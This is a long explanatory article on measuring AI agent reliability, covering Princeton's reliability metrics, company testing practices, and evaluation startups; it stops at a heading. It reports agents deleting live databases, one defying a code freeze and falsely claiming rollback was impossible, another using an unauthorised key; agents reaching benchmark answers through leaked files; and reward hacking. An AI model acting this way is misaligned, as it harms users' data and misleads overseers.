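Engineers who build safety-critical systems define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from Princeton University, compared safety practices in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial process control. It found four recurring requirements and adopted them as the dimensions of reliability for agents. Consistency means a system behaves the same way under the same conditions, as flight-critical software must. Robustness means it copes when conditions get worse, which is why aviation sensors must pass tests at extreme temperatures and under vibration. Predictability means people know how and when it is likely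 to fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has modelled thousands of ways in which a reactor could go wrong. Safety means failures do limited harm.

The team could not adopt the engineers' failure rates. There is no agreed definition of failure for agents, since an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, so there is no fixed set from which to calculate a rate. The software and data around an agent also keep changing. The team therefore measured behaviour on scales from 0 to 1. An aircraft designer can compare a component's failure rate with a regulator's target, but a consistency score of 0.8 does not correspond to any particular probability of an accident.

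### Twelve measurements

The team split the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each of which rises as the agent improves:

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent always passes or always fails a given task |
| | Action mix | It uses the same kinds of action on each run |
| | Action order | It takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
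| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | Accuracy holds up when the same instruction has different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks on which the agent claims 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | The agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong |
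| | Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks a rule on few tasks |
| | Harm severity | The violations that occur are minor |

Outcome consistency comes from running each of *T* tasks several times and recording the share of runs that succeed on task *t*, written *p̂ₜ*:

C = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent B scores 1. Agent A's long-run score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With only five runs per task, A would score about 0.49 on average, because an unreliable agent sometimes gets five identical results by luck. The published scores are therefore probably somewhat too high.

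The predictability metrics show whether a shop could make use of B's regular failures. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If B says 80 every time, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The shop then can't tell which requests need a person. If B says 100 on the tasks it solves and 0 on the others, it scores 1 on all three predictability metrics, and the shop can safely automate four requests in five.

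The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The team reports safety separately because averaging would hide rare disasters, such as when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. The safety score is calculated by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1.

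### What improved and what did not

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent has an airline's database and policies, and another language model plays the customer. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

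The plan was to run every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Some separate runs used five paraphrases of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate hasty typing. Others changed the formats of dates and field names or injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

The paper's main finding is that agents became much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following clearly improved, but outcome consistency hardly did, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model on Princeton's GAIA leaderboard, scored 0.57 for discrimination there, barely better than guessing.

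The team also publishes its results on a dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku give these scores:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
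| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score is nearly as high as GPT-5.5's because it fails most tasks every time. The number of tasks each model solved every time is more useful, and it can be worked out from the scores. The paper specifies five runs per task, but these figures fit three, since every accuracy is a whole number of 78ths and 78 is three runs of 26 tasks. With three runs, a task with mixed results contributes 1/9 to the consistency score and any other task contributes 1. GPT-5.5 must therefore have had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. Given their accuracies, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13, and Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three.

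Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, pass^3 rose from roughly 48% to 71%, while outcome consistency rose by the equivalent of one task. A customer would say the newer agent is much more reliable. The finding that reliability has barely improved depends on a definition that deliberately leaves out how often the agent is right. That definition is useful for finding out why an agent fails, but buyers should also look at pass^k.

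The overall reliability score can also be high for a weak model. Claude 3 Haiku solves a fifth of the tasks on τ-bench but gets 0.70 for overall reliability, and its robustness, 0.98, is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, and a model that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose. Because weak models can already score this high, the scale partly explains a slow rise in overall reliability.

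Nearly every model did well on the fault test, possibly because the test was easy. According to the published pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of tool calls return an injected error to the agent. The team says its disturbances cover a small part of what agents meet in use.

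Paraphrased instructions produced larger differences. On GAIA, some models lost about a third of their accuracy and one lost none. Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that changed the task. One published example, which uses a stronger style of paraphrase than the main results, turned a customer's "3 checked bags" into "a few bags with me---three total", omitting that the bags are checked.

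The consistency and GAIA results also needed corrections. The preprint's formula gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless every run had the same result, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used it for the consistency scores of 30% to 75% they announced in *New Paper*. With the corrected formula, the models' averages over both benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. On GAIA, the team found that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked both routes before the final version.

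The team also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different one might give different results. GPT-4o, an older model, judged whether agents had broken rules and how badly. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. The tests ran at temperature zero, which removes one source of variation, so an agent running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

### Would more capability be enough?

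Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, as A and B do, so it is useful to measure reliability separately. This might become unnecessary if models keep getting more accurate, because an agent that solves every task is also perfectly consistent and can correctly claim 100% confidence every time. The Princeton team accepts this for perfect agents, but points out that current agents are far from perfect and that people keep giving them harder tasks.

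On τ-bench, the objection is stronger than the team allows, because the number of tasks that GPT-5.5 always solves rose along with its accuracy. The GAIA results support the team. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly, but its outcome consistency was only 0.60, and the team found it no more reliable overall than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.7 did not improve on its predecessor on GAIA either. Greater capability seems to have made agents dependable sooner on short tasks with fixed tools than on open-ended web tasks.

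There is also some evidence that developers can improve reliability without making the model more capable. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested the three sizes of GPT-5.6 on 87 command-line tasks, with two attempts at each. The researchers added rules to the harness that reminded the agent or blocked an action at points where earlier runs had gone wrong. With these rules, the largest version, Sol, solved 73.6% of tasks on both attempts, up from 64.4%, while the share it solved at least once changed by only 1.2 points, or one task. The two smaller versions gained 3.4 and 5.7 points on the stricter measure. Both researchers work for Failproof AI, and two attempts per task leave a lot of room for chance. The rules also came from failures the researchers had already seen, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. But the result is what one would expect if many failures are lapses on tasks the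 model can already do.

The Princeton measures are already spreading to regulated industries. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls measures of this kind "fairly standard" and recommends setting a minimum for each before testing begins, without combining them into one score. How high the minimum should be depends on who checks the work. Many programmers adopted coding assistants while the tools were still unreliable, because a person reads the suggested code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful when someone checks its work this way, but the Princeton team considers it unacceptable for work that nobody reviews.

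## What companies learned when they put AI into their products

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies. He was nine days into building an app with Replit, a service that lets people without programming skills make software by describing what they want to an agent. The database covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but nobody was checking each step of the agent's work.

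SaaStr, Lemkin's organisation, published an account that puts much of the blame on the design of Replit's service. Replit kept a single database for development and live use, so an agent trying things out could reach the real records. Lemkin had assumed there were two. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data, then wrongly told him that it was impossible to roll back to an earlier version. He recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly invented test results and data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but models generate such explanations after the event, so they are poor evidence of the cause.

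Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for every published app. SaaStr pointed out that a planning mode still does not enforce a freeze.

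Testing how well the agent writes programs would not have revealed any of this. Replit could have found the shared database without running the agent at all, because an engineer who looked at the design could see that one bad command would reach live data. The agent's behaviour is harder to test, since failures of this kind are presumably rare. Suppose an agent destroys data in one session out of 1,000. The chance that *n* test sessions include at least one such failure is

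1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 sessions, 100 test sessions have about a 10% chance of showing the failure, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. If a tester recreates conditions that raise the failure rate to one in 20, such as a freeze, a long session and an empty query result together, about 60 sessions give the same chance. But someone has to think of that combination beforehand, and the grader has to compare the whole database before and after, because an agent can finish its task and also delete something unrelated. A tester could easily have caught the false statement about rollback by asking the agent how to restore the data and comparing its answer with the manual.

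Keeping test data separate from live data does not protect the live data if an AI agent can reach both. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, it ran into a login problem, found an access key meant for another purpose, and used the key to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume also held the latest backups, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover at that point was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

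PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. Such rules may make a deletion less likely, but a key without permission to delete would have made it impossible. Listing the permissions of every key the agent could reach would have revealed the danger before it started work. Most details of both cases come from founders who had lost data and had reason to blame their suppliers, although Masad confirmed the central facts of Lemkin's case.

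### How companies check their agents

Many companies limit what their AI agents can do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in use or in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change anything. About half of the agents in the survey serve the company's own employees, and mistakes there do less harm.

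All survey questions were optional, so each result has its own denominator:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| "Core technical performance" is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |
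| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of deployed agents were evaluated by humans. The paper concludes that these agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the survey doesn't show how many rely mainly on it. With 31 answers, chance alone could also move the figure by about 15 points either way. The paper names reliability as the top challenge, which its interviews support better than its survey does, because the survey category "core technical performance" also covers speed, scale and computing costs.

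The participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, and every team interviewed had deployed an agent to real users. Companies with less expertise probably tested less than these teams. Testing tools have spread since 2025, so the share of teams without a benchmark may have fallen.

The teams had practical reasons for not building a benchmark. Two needed months to collect and label data, and one that sells voice agents customises each for a different client, so a test written for one client does not fit the next. A programming agent's work can be checked quickly by running tests on the code, but a team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval learns of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient has to wait. Many teams therefore use A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Five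 of the 20 teams did build a benchmark, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

### Why results often lead to no repair

Companies that collect test results often have trouble using them. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from healthcare to car making, for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Seventeen of them struggled to turn test results into improvements.

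Most of them relied on people to judge quality. Fifteen consulted experts, 17 collected feedback from users, and 12 began with "vibe checks", trying the product and judging it by feel. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for many fictional characters, asked whether the lines sounded like a real person when spoken, and entered marks in a spreadsheet. Only three used a language model as a judge. One participant described public benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product.

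Results from user tests can be too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her judgement but did not know whether to change the prompt, the length of the answers or the flow of the conversation.

A precise score can be just as hard to use, because it covers all of a product's parts together. For example, a chatbot might search a company's documents and answer from what it finds. If the search finds the right document 70% of the time and the model then answers correctly 86% of the time, users get a correct answer in about 60% of cases. They also get about 60% if the search succeeds 95% of the time and the model 63%. The first chatbot needs a better search, while the second needs a better prompt or model. Testers can tell which part is failing by giving the model the right document and checking its answer, but this takes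 a lot of work when a product has six or seven interacting parts.

Some teams give up at this point. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if the chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how well its answers follow from the source documents. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described teams that learned of faults late in development and launched anyway. That participant had found that it worked better for a team to list what must never happen, turn each item into a requirement, and link every test to a requirement. A failed test then at least shows which requirement the product doesn't meet.

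Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. Their argument is convincing for tone or humour, which no program can grade well, but much less so for a refund or a dosage, which can be checked against a right answer. Nineteen interviews also cannot show how common the problem is across companies.

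### Passing the test and failing the customer

Testing before release does not catch every fault. In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 61% of respondents whose companies test before release had seen a feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year.

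That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it counts companies with at least one such failure. Suppose a company releases ten features a year, and each has a 9% chance of passing its tests and then failing a customer. The chance of at least one failure during the year is

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

The published results omit how many features the companies released and how many faults their tests stopped, so they cannot show whether the tests were effective.

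VentureBeat also asked companies with autonomous agents whether the agents may make some changes to live systems based on automated checks, without human approval. In July, 75% already allowed this or were building toward it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, with 32% allowing it for certain low-risk cases and 24% working on it. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

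So many companies are unlikely to have changed their minds within a month. Each survey had a separate group of volunteers, and more of the August group had the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). Plumb notes that the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, and takes this as a sign of a real shift among the surveyed organisations. But the buyers in the two surveys were different people too. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys. Growth that fast is hard to believe, so the groups probably differed in more than seniority.

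Earlier surveys in the series make it even less clear whether trust in automated checks is rising or falling. In one, carried by Machine Learning Times, 50% of organisations had released a feature that passed testing and then failed. Renascence puts the July figure at 49% of 108 companies, and says that companies with such failures were moving faster to take people out of deployment decisions, the opposite of the August account. Such failures are common among VentureBeat's respondents in all these surveys.

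Surveys that vendors pay for are even weaker evidence, because they tend to find that companies lack whatever the sponsor sells. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a poll of more than 2,500 leaders by Sinch, which sells customer messaging services. It found that 74% had shut down or rolled back an AI customer-service agent, rising to 81% among companies with the most mature safeguards. Sinch says this is because better monitoring exposes failures sooner, but companies may equally have built the safeguards after a failure. Sinch also says communications infrastructure should provide much of this safety work.

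Express Computer's *86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents; but just 34% trust them* reports that only 34% of 409 technology managers trusted their agents' actions in a Forrester Consulting survey for Boomi. The clearest difference between companies that trusted their agents and those that did not was integration software, which Boomi sells. ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports that people still verified seven in ten decisions by agents, based on a survey of 919 leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. That fits with what Pan and colleagues found, but none of these percentages reliably measures how common a problem is.

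### One product, from first draft to model upgrade

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) is a primer for managers that divides testing into three stages: specify, measure and improve. OpenAI sells the models these managers would be testing, and it offers no data on whether companies that follow the advice do better. It also acknowledges that there are no definitive methods yet. But the stages resemble what Pan and colleagues saw in teams with their own benchmarks. Those teams start with a set of questions and correct answers, collect data from real use, and expand the set with experts' help.

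A hypothetical heating repair company gets 200 emails a day and wants an agent to turn them into bookings. OpenAI recommends starting with a small team that includes people who know the work, so the company picks a dispatcher, a heating engineer and a programmer. They write the agent's purpose in one sentence: turn each repair email into the right booking, or hand it to a person. Then they list the decisions the agent has to make, such as how urgent the fault is and which appointment to offer.

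**Reading the first outputs.** The programmer builds a rough version and runs it on 80 old emails. (OpenAI suggests reviewing 50 to 100 outputs.) The team reads all 80 results and finds 22 wrong. It sorts them by type:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong urgency | 9 |
| An appointment that is not free | 6 |
| Only one of two faults dealt with | 4 |
| A reply the dispatcher would never send | 3 |

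This list connects bad results to things the team can repair, a connection most of van der Maden's interviewees lacked. The calendar tool, not the model, caused the six impossible appointments by listing engineers' holidays as free time, and the programmer fixes the tool in an hour. The urgency errors need clearer instructions.

**Building the reference set.** OpenAI calls the reference set a "golden set", a collection of examples paired with the result that the company's best experts would want. The team takes 150 routine emails from the past year. About one email in 200 reports a gas smell or a carbon monoxide alarm, so a random sample of 150 would probably contain at most one. The team therefore writes 30 emergency emails and scores them separately. Two dispatchers label all the emails independently and disagree about an elderly customer whose radiators are lukewarm. The company has never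 had a rule for this case and has to make one before it can judge whether the agent is right.

The tests run on a copy of the calendar, including days when it is nearly full. A program checks the bookings, and a second language model judges the replies to customers. To check that model, the dispatcher reads 100 replies without seeing its verdicts. She rejects 20. The model rejected 12 of those, plus four that she accepts. They agree on 88 replies, but a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with her on 80, and the model missed eight of the 20 bad replies. The programmer uses those eight to rewrite the grading model's instructions, and the dispatcher then needs a fresh batch of replies to check it again.

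OpenAI advises repeating such audits regularly. In the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed, every team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Two teams sent an answer to an expert when the judge had low confidence in its rating, and had experts read a random sample of the rest.

A **release gate** is a rule that decides whether a version may go to customers. It works best if the team sets it before seeing the results, because a team that has spent three months on a product can easily find reasons to accept a low score. The heating company requires the agent to get at least 90% of routine emails right. For emergencies it requires a pass^3 of 100%, so the agent has to get all 30 emails right on all three attempts.

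The agent passes, with 94% on routine emails and no mistakes in 90 attempts at emergencies. Those 90 attempts could not rule out a true failure rate of about 3% even if they were independent, and three attempts at the same email are not. The company therefore adds a rule, independent of the model, that also sends any email containing "gas" or "carbon monoxide" straight to a person. It also releases the agent in stages. At first the agent only drafts bookings and the dispatcher approves them. Then it books routine jobs on its own for customers who have volunteered to try it, a step that the research firm Forrester recommends before a general release.

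After launch, the company logs each email, what the agent did and how the job turned out. Every week the dispatcher reads 50 random cases and every case that led to a complaint or a second visit. OpenAI recommends this mix of scheduled samples and costly or ambiguous cases. In the first cold week, customers email photos of frozen pipes. The agent cannot open the photos, so it books ordinary appointments. The team adds a new error type to its list and twelve of these emails to the reference set.

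In spring the vendor releases a stronger model, and the company tests it on the original 180 emails before switching. The score on routine emails rises from 94% to 98%, while the score on emergencies falls from 30 out of 30 to 21. The new model identifies all 30 as urgent, but in nine cases it starts with a sentence of explanation. The company's software looks for the word "EMERGENCY" at the beginning of the answer, so it puts those nine emails in the ordinary queue.

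Since emergencies are only one email in 200, the expected success rate on real traffic is

0.995 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.70 ≈ 97.9%

which is almost four points better than before. A company that looked only at the average would have upgraded at once. The keyword rule would have caught most of the misfiled emails, but not one from a customer who writes that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs. The company keeps the old model for two more days while the programmer makes the software accept only answers in a fixed format, and the new model then passes the gate.

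Pan and colleagues describe teams whose prompts and tests had become so closely fitted to one model that a newer one broke the product. These teams ran the old and new models side by side. Of the 20 teams, 14 had not trained models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the training with each new version.

### Whose checks count for most

Some people in the industry think a company's own tests are the ones that matter. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026), an opinion piece by a start-up's co-founder, presents in-house evaluation as a new source of competitive advantage. OpenAI similarly argues that a company's logs and its experts' judgements form a dataset that rivals cannot easily copy. In McConnon's *AI’s new benchmark rule*, Sumuk Shashidhar of the AI platform Hugging Face argues that for many uses, what matters most is how well a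 model does your specific task.

The heating company's experience supports this, because no public benchmark would have revealed that its software ignored nine emergencies. Writing such tests is also getting cheaper. Shashidhar's team built YourBench, a tool that generates a benchmark from a company's documents, and used it to recreate seven sections of the MMLU exam for less than $15 in computing. The models ranked in the same order as on the original. But Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, told McConnon that success on MMLU does not mean the tool will be good at anything else. Exam subjects have settled answers, but a company's documents may not cover problems such as lukewarm radiators.

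However, the researcher Shayne Longpre argues in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that companies also need outside evaluation. Outsiders can take part in much larger numbers, and they are more independent and bring expertise the company lacks. An in-house test covers only the failures its writers imagined. Lemkin never thought his test and live data might be in one database, and Replit's engineers may never have considered that a customer would assume the two were separate. Insiders can also ignore their own results, as the team with the groundedness score seemed ready to do.

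In-house tests are the better guide to which model or prompt the heating company should use, because outsiders do not know what it counts as urgent. The tests are much less useful for convincing a customer, who cannot know what the company left out of them. Some companies now buy help from start-ups that specialise in testing, and a company that may be liable for what its chatbot tells people has an extra reason to want outside evidence.

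Others doubt that any automated test does as much as a person reading the output. In VentureBeat's August survey, 30% of respondents expected reliability spending to grow most in human review, 26% in monitoring and 21% in automated evaluation, though the gap between the first two could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues suggest that companies may keep designing human review into their agents even as models improve.

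If the dispatcher needs three minutes to answer an email herself and 30 seconds to check a draft, the heating company's 200 daily emails take her ten hours without the agent and 100 minutes with it. Full automation would save only another 100 minutes and would remove the check that stops the worst mistakes.

Human review has limits too. It prevents harm only if the software waits for approval, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. One of van der Maden's interviewees said that "humans don't scale", and another found that colleagues thought testing was boring. A dispatcher who sees 49 good drafts for every bad one will probably start to skim.

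Her corrections are also useful for testing. If 2% of the drafts are wrong and she catches them all, she corrects four a day. Over a working year, that gives the company about 1,000 real errors with the right answers attached, far more than its team could have invented.

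## The business of selling tests

The heating company's dispatcher can say what the right answer to a repair email is. A bank that wants to know which model reads loan agreements best needs lawyers to write the tasks, and the next bank needs nearly the same ones. If writing a test costs *F* and running it for one customer costs *c*, a firm with *n* customers breaks even by charging each of them

*F*/*n* + *c*

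A test that costs $400,000 to write adds $20,000 to each bill if 20 customers share the cost. A specialist can also keep the tasks secret from the developers of the models, which developers cannot do when they write their own tests. Customers come back for new tests when the old ones no longer separate the models well enough. Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on professional work, replaced its CorpFin benchmark with one on spreadsheet modelling for this reason in May 2026, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Investing in Vals*. They work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had just invested in Vals.

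### Four kinds of seller

Vals writes benchmark tasks with experts in fields such as law, finance and medicine, keeps the tasks private, and charges companies for testing their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals results in the documents they publish with their models. Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, announced on 13 August that Vals, which he co-founded, had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. He also wrote that revenue had grown to eight times the total for 2025, but he gave no amount, and the 2025 total was probably low. The Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3 reported a staff of eight in *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar*.

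Patronus AI sells simulated workplaces, replicas of websites and company software where an agent can attempt a whole job without touching a live system. *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $50 million in June 2026, bringing its total funding to $70 million, and that its revenue had grown fifteenfold in a year. A conventional replica is ordinary software with a database. Patronus is training a model to replace that software by predicting how the system would respond when, for example, the agent clicks a button. This saves engineers from building every workplace by hand, but a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong grade. In *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence*, Patronus compared its model with two leading general-purpose models. Its own came first at coding, dialogue, research and general tool use,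 but last at graphical interfaces, where much office work takes place.

Other firms sell tools that companies use to write their own tests. Promptfoo makes a free, open-source one that programmers use to grade their AI products and attack them to find weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, and claimed that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies trusted its tools. It plans to build them into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside companies, and to keep the open-source version going. Once the sale closes, programmers who use Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's model and a rival's will be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. The risk of bias is modest as long as anyone can read the grading code. Investors are also funding more specialized tools. Coval, which tests voice agents, raised $28 million in July 2026, according to Latham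 & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it.

Arena turned a public leaderboard into a company. Visitors still compare anonymous models and vote for free, but since September 2025 Arena has also sold AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with those visitors. The service's annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay by use, so revenue could fall as fast as it grew. Investors still put in $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

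### Why AI developers buy tests

Most of these sellers count AI developers among their main customers. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers of Arena. An investor in Patronus told Dina that virtually every leading AI laboratory buys from the company. Developers buy tests partly because they compare many versions of a model before releasing one and want an outside score to publish at launch, and partly because they can train models on the same material they use to test them.

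The shop's refund test consists of requests, a copy of the order database, a set of tools and a program that grades the result. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, needs exactly these pieces. The model attempts the task several times, the program grades each attempt, and the training software then adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

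Δθ ∝ Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(attempt *i*)

Here θ is the set of numbers that make up the model, *r*ᵢ is the grade of attempt *i*, and *r̄* is the average grade. The last term is the change in θ that would make attempt *i* more likely. Suppose the model tries one refund eight times and succeeds three times. The average grade is 0.375, so training pushes the model towards each successful attempt with a weight of 0.625 and away from each failed one with a weight of 0.375. Over thousands of tasks, the changes that point in the same direction add up to a general skill.

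If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every bracket in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore requires tasks that the model can sometimes do, and the developer needs harder ones as the model improves. Inbar and Levine (2026) call this range the "Goldilocks Zone" in *Simulating the Digital World* and argue that people cannot write such tasks by hand fast enough. They work for Greenfield Partners, which led the Patronus round and profits if developers agree. But the formula supports their claim that new tasks are needed, and a seller of tests faces a similar problem when a test becomes saturated.

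A careless grader also does much more harm in training than in testing. In a test, the shop's second grader, which read only the conversation, only inflated the score. In training, the same grader would reward the agent for promising the right refund while entering a wrong one, so the agent would do this more often. Engineers call this reward hacking. Inbar and Levine consider grading that avoids such shortcuts one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning. That difficulty helps explain why firms experienced in evaluation are entering the market for training.

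Patronus's founders became known for tools that test language models, and the company now describes a shift from fixed test sets to environments where agents learn. In a press release, it says the environments help systems "train, evaluate, and improve" (Patronus AI, 2026). Deeptune, a competitor, builds simulated workplaces for accounting, customer support and software engineering. Its chief executive, Tim Lupo, told Fortune (2026) that today's models are like pilots who have only read books and watched tutorials. Flight simulators are a good comparison for these environments, because airlines use simulators both to train pilots and to examine them.

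Selling training material brings in far more money than selling tests. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as companies that hire people to label and grade training data. Arena's revenue of $100 million a year is small by comparison. Handshake was nearing $1 billion a year from AI training in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Mercor was at $2 billion in June, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, research for investors in private companies. The comparison is rough because these firms sell mostly training material, but a company that builds good tests has a strong reason to sell them as training material too.

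### Keeping test tasks out of training

Suppose a model solves 60% of a certain kind of office task. A laboratory buys half of the tasks in a 100-task benchmark and trains on them until the model solves 96% of those. The training also teaches it something general, so its success rate on tasks it has never seen rises to 66%. Its score on the whole benchmark is then

0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 66% = 81%

The model's score has risen by 21 points, but the model itself has improved by only six. Nobody has cheated in the ordinary sense, because the laboratory paid for the tasks, but a bank that reads the score will expect too much of the model.

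Vals AI tries to prevent this by dividing the material for most of its benchmarks into three sets. It publishes a small set so that anyone can see what the tasks look like, and licenses a larger private set to companies for their own checks. It never shares the third set, the test set, and its published benchmarks include only results on that set. Vals also offers statistical evidence that scores on the licensed set agree with scores on the test set, so developers can use their licensed-set scores to estimate how they would do on the test set.

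That agreement holds only while developers use the licensed set for checking. If a laboratory trained on it, the model's score there would rise faster than its score on the test set, and the old correlation would no longer apply. The published result would still be much better protected than in the office example, because the model would not have practised on the test tasks. Some of the gain on the test set would also be real, since models are supposed to learn from similar tasks in training. The remaining danger is that the model improves more at the kinds of task Vals writes than at the work they represent.

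Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the developer runs the model on its own computers, as most leading developers do. To test such a model, Vals has to send the questions through the developer's systems, even if it keeps the answers to itself. Li and colleagues write that Vals limits the number of runs, which reduces the exposure. For the runs it does carry out, Vals has to rely on the developer's promise not to collect the questions.

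Arena has no fixed tasks to leak, but its visitors' votes decide the public ranking, and Sacra describes Arena as selling the aggregated preferences back to the laboratories. Singh and colleagues had already found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-style questions while helping little elsewhere. A developer that buys a detailed analysis of what visitors like can aim for the same gain. Arena has no obvious way to hide its visitors' preferences from developers the way Vals can hide a test set.

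### What a test costs

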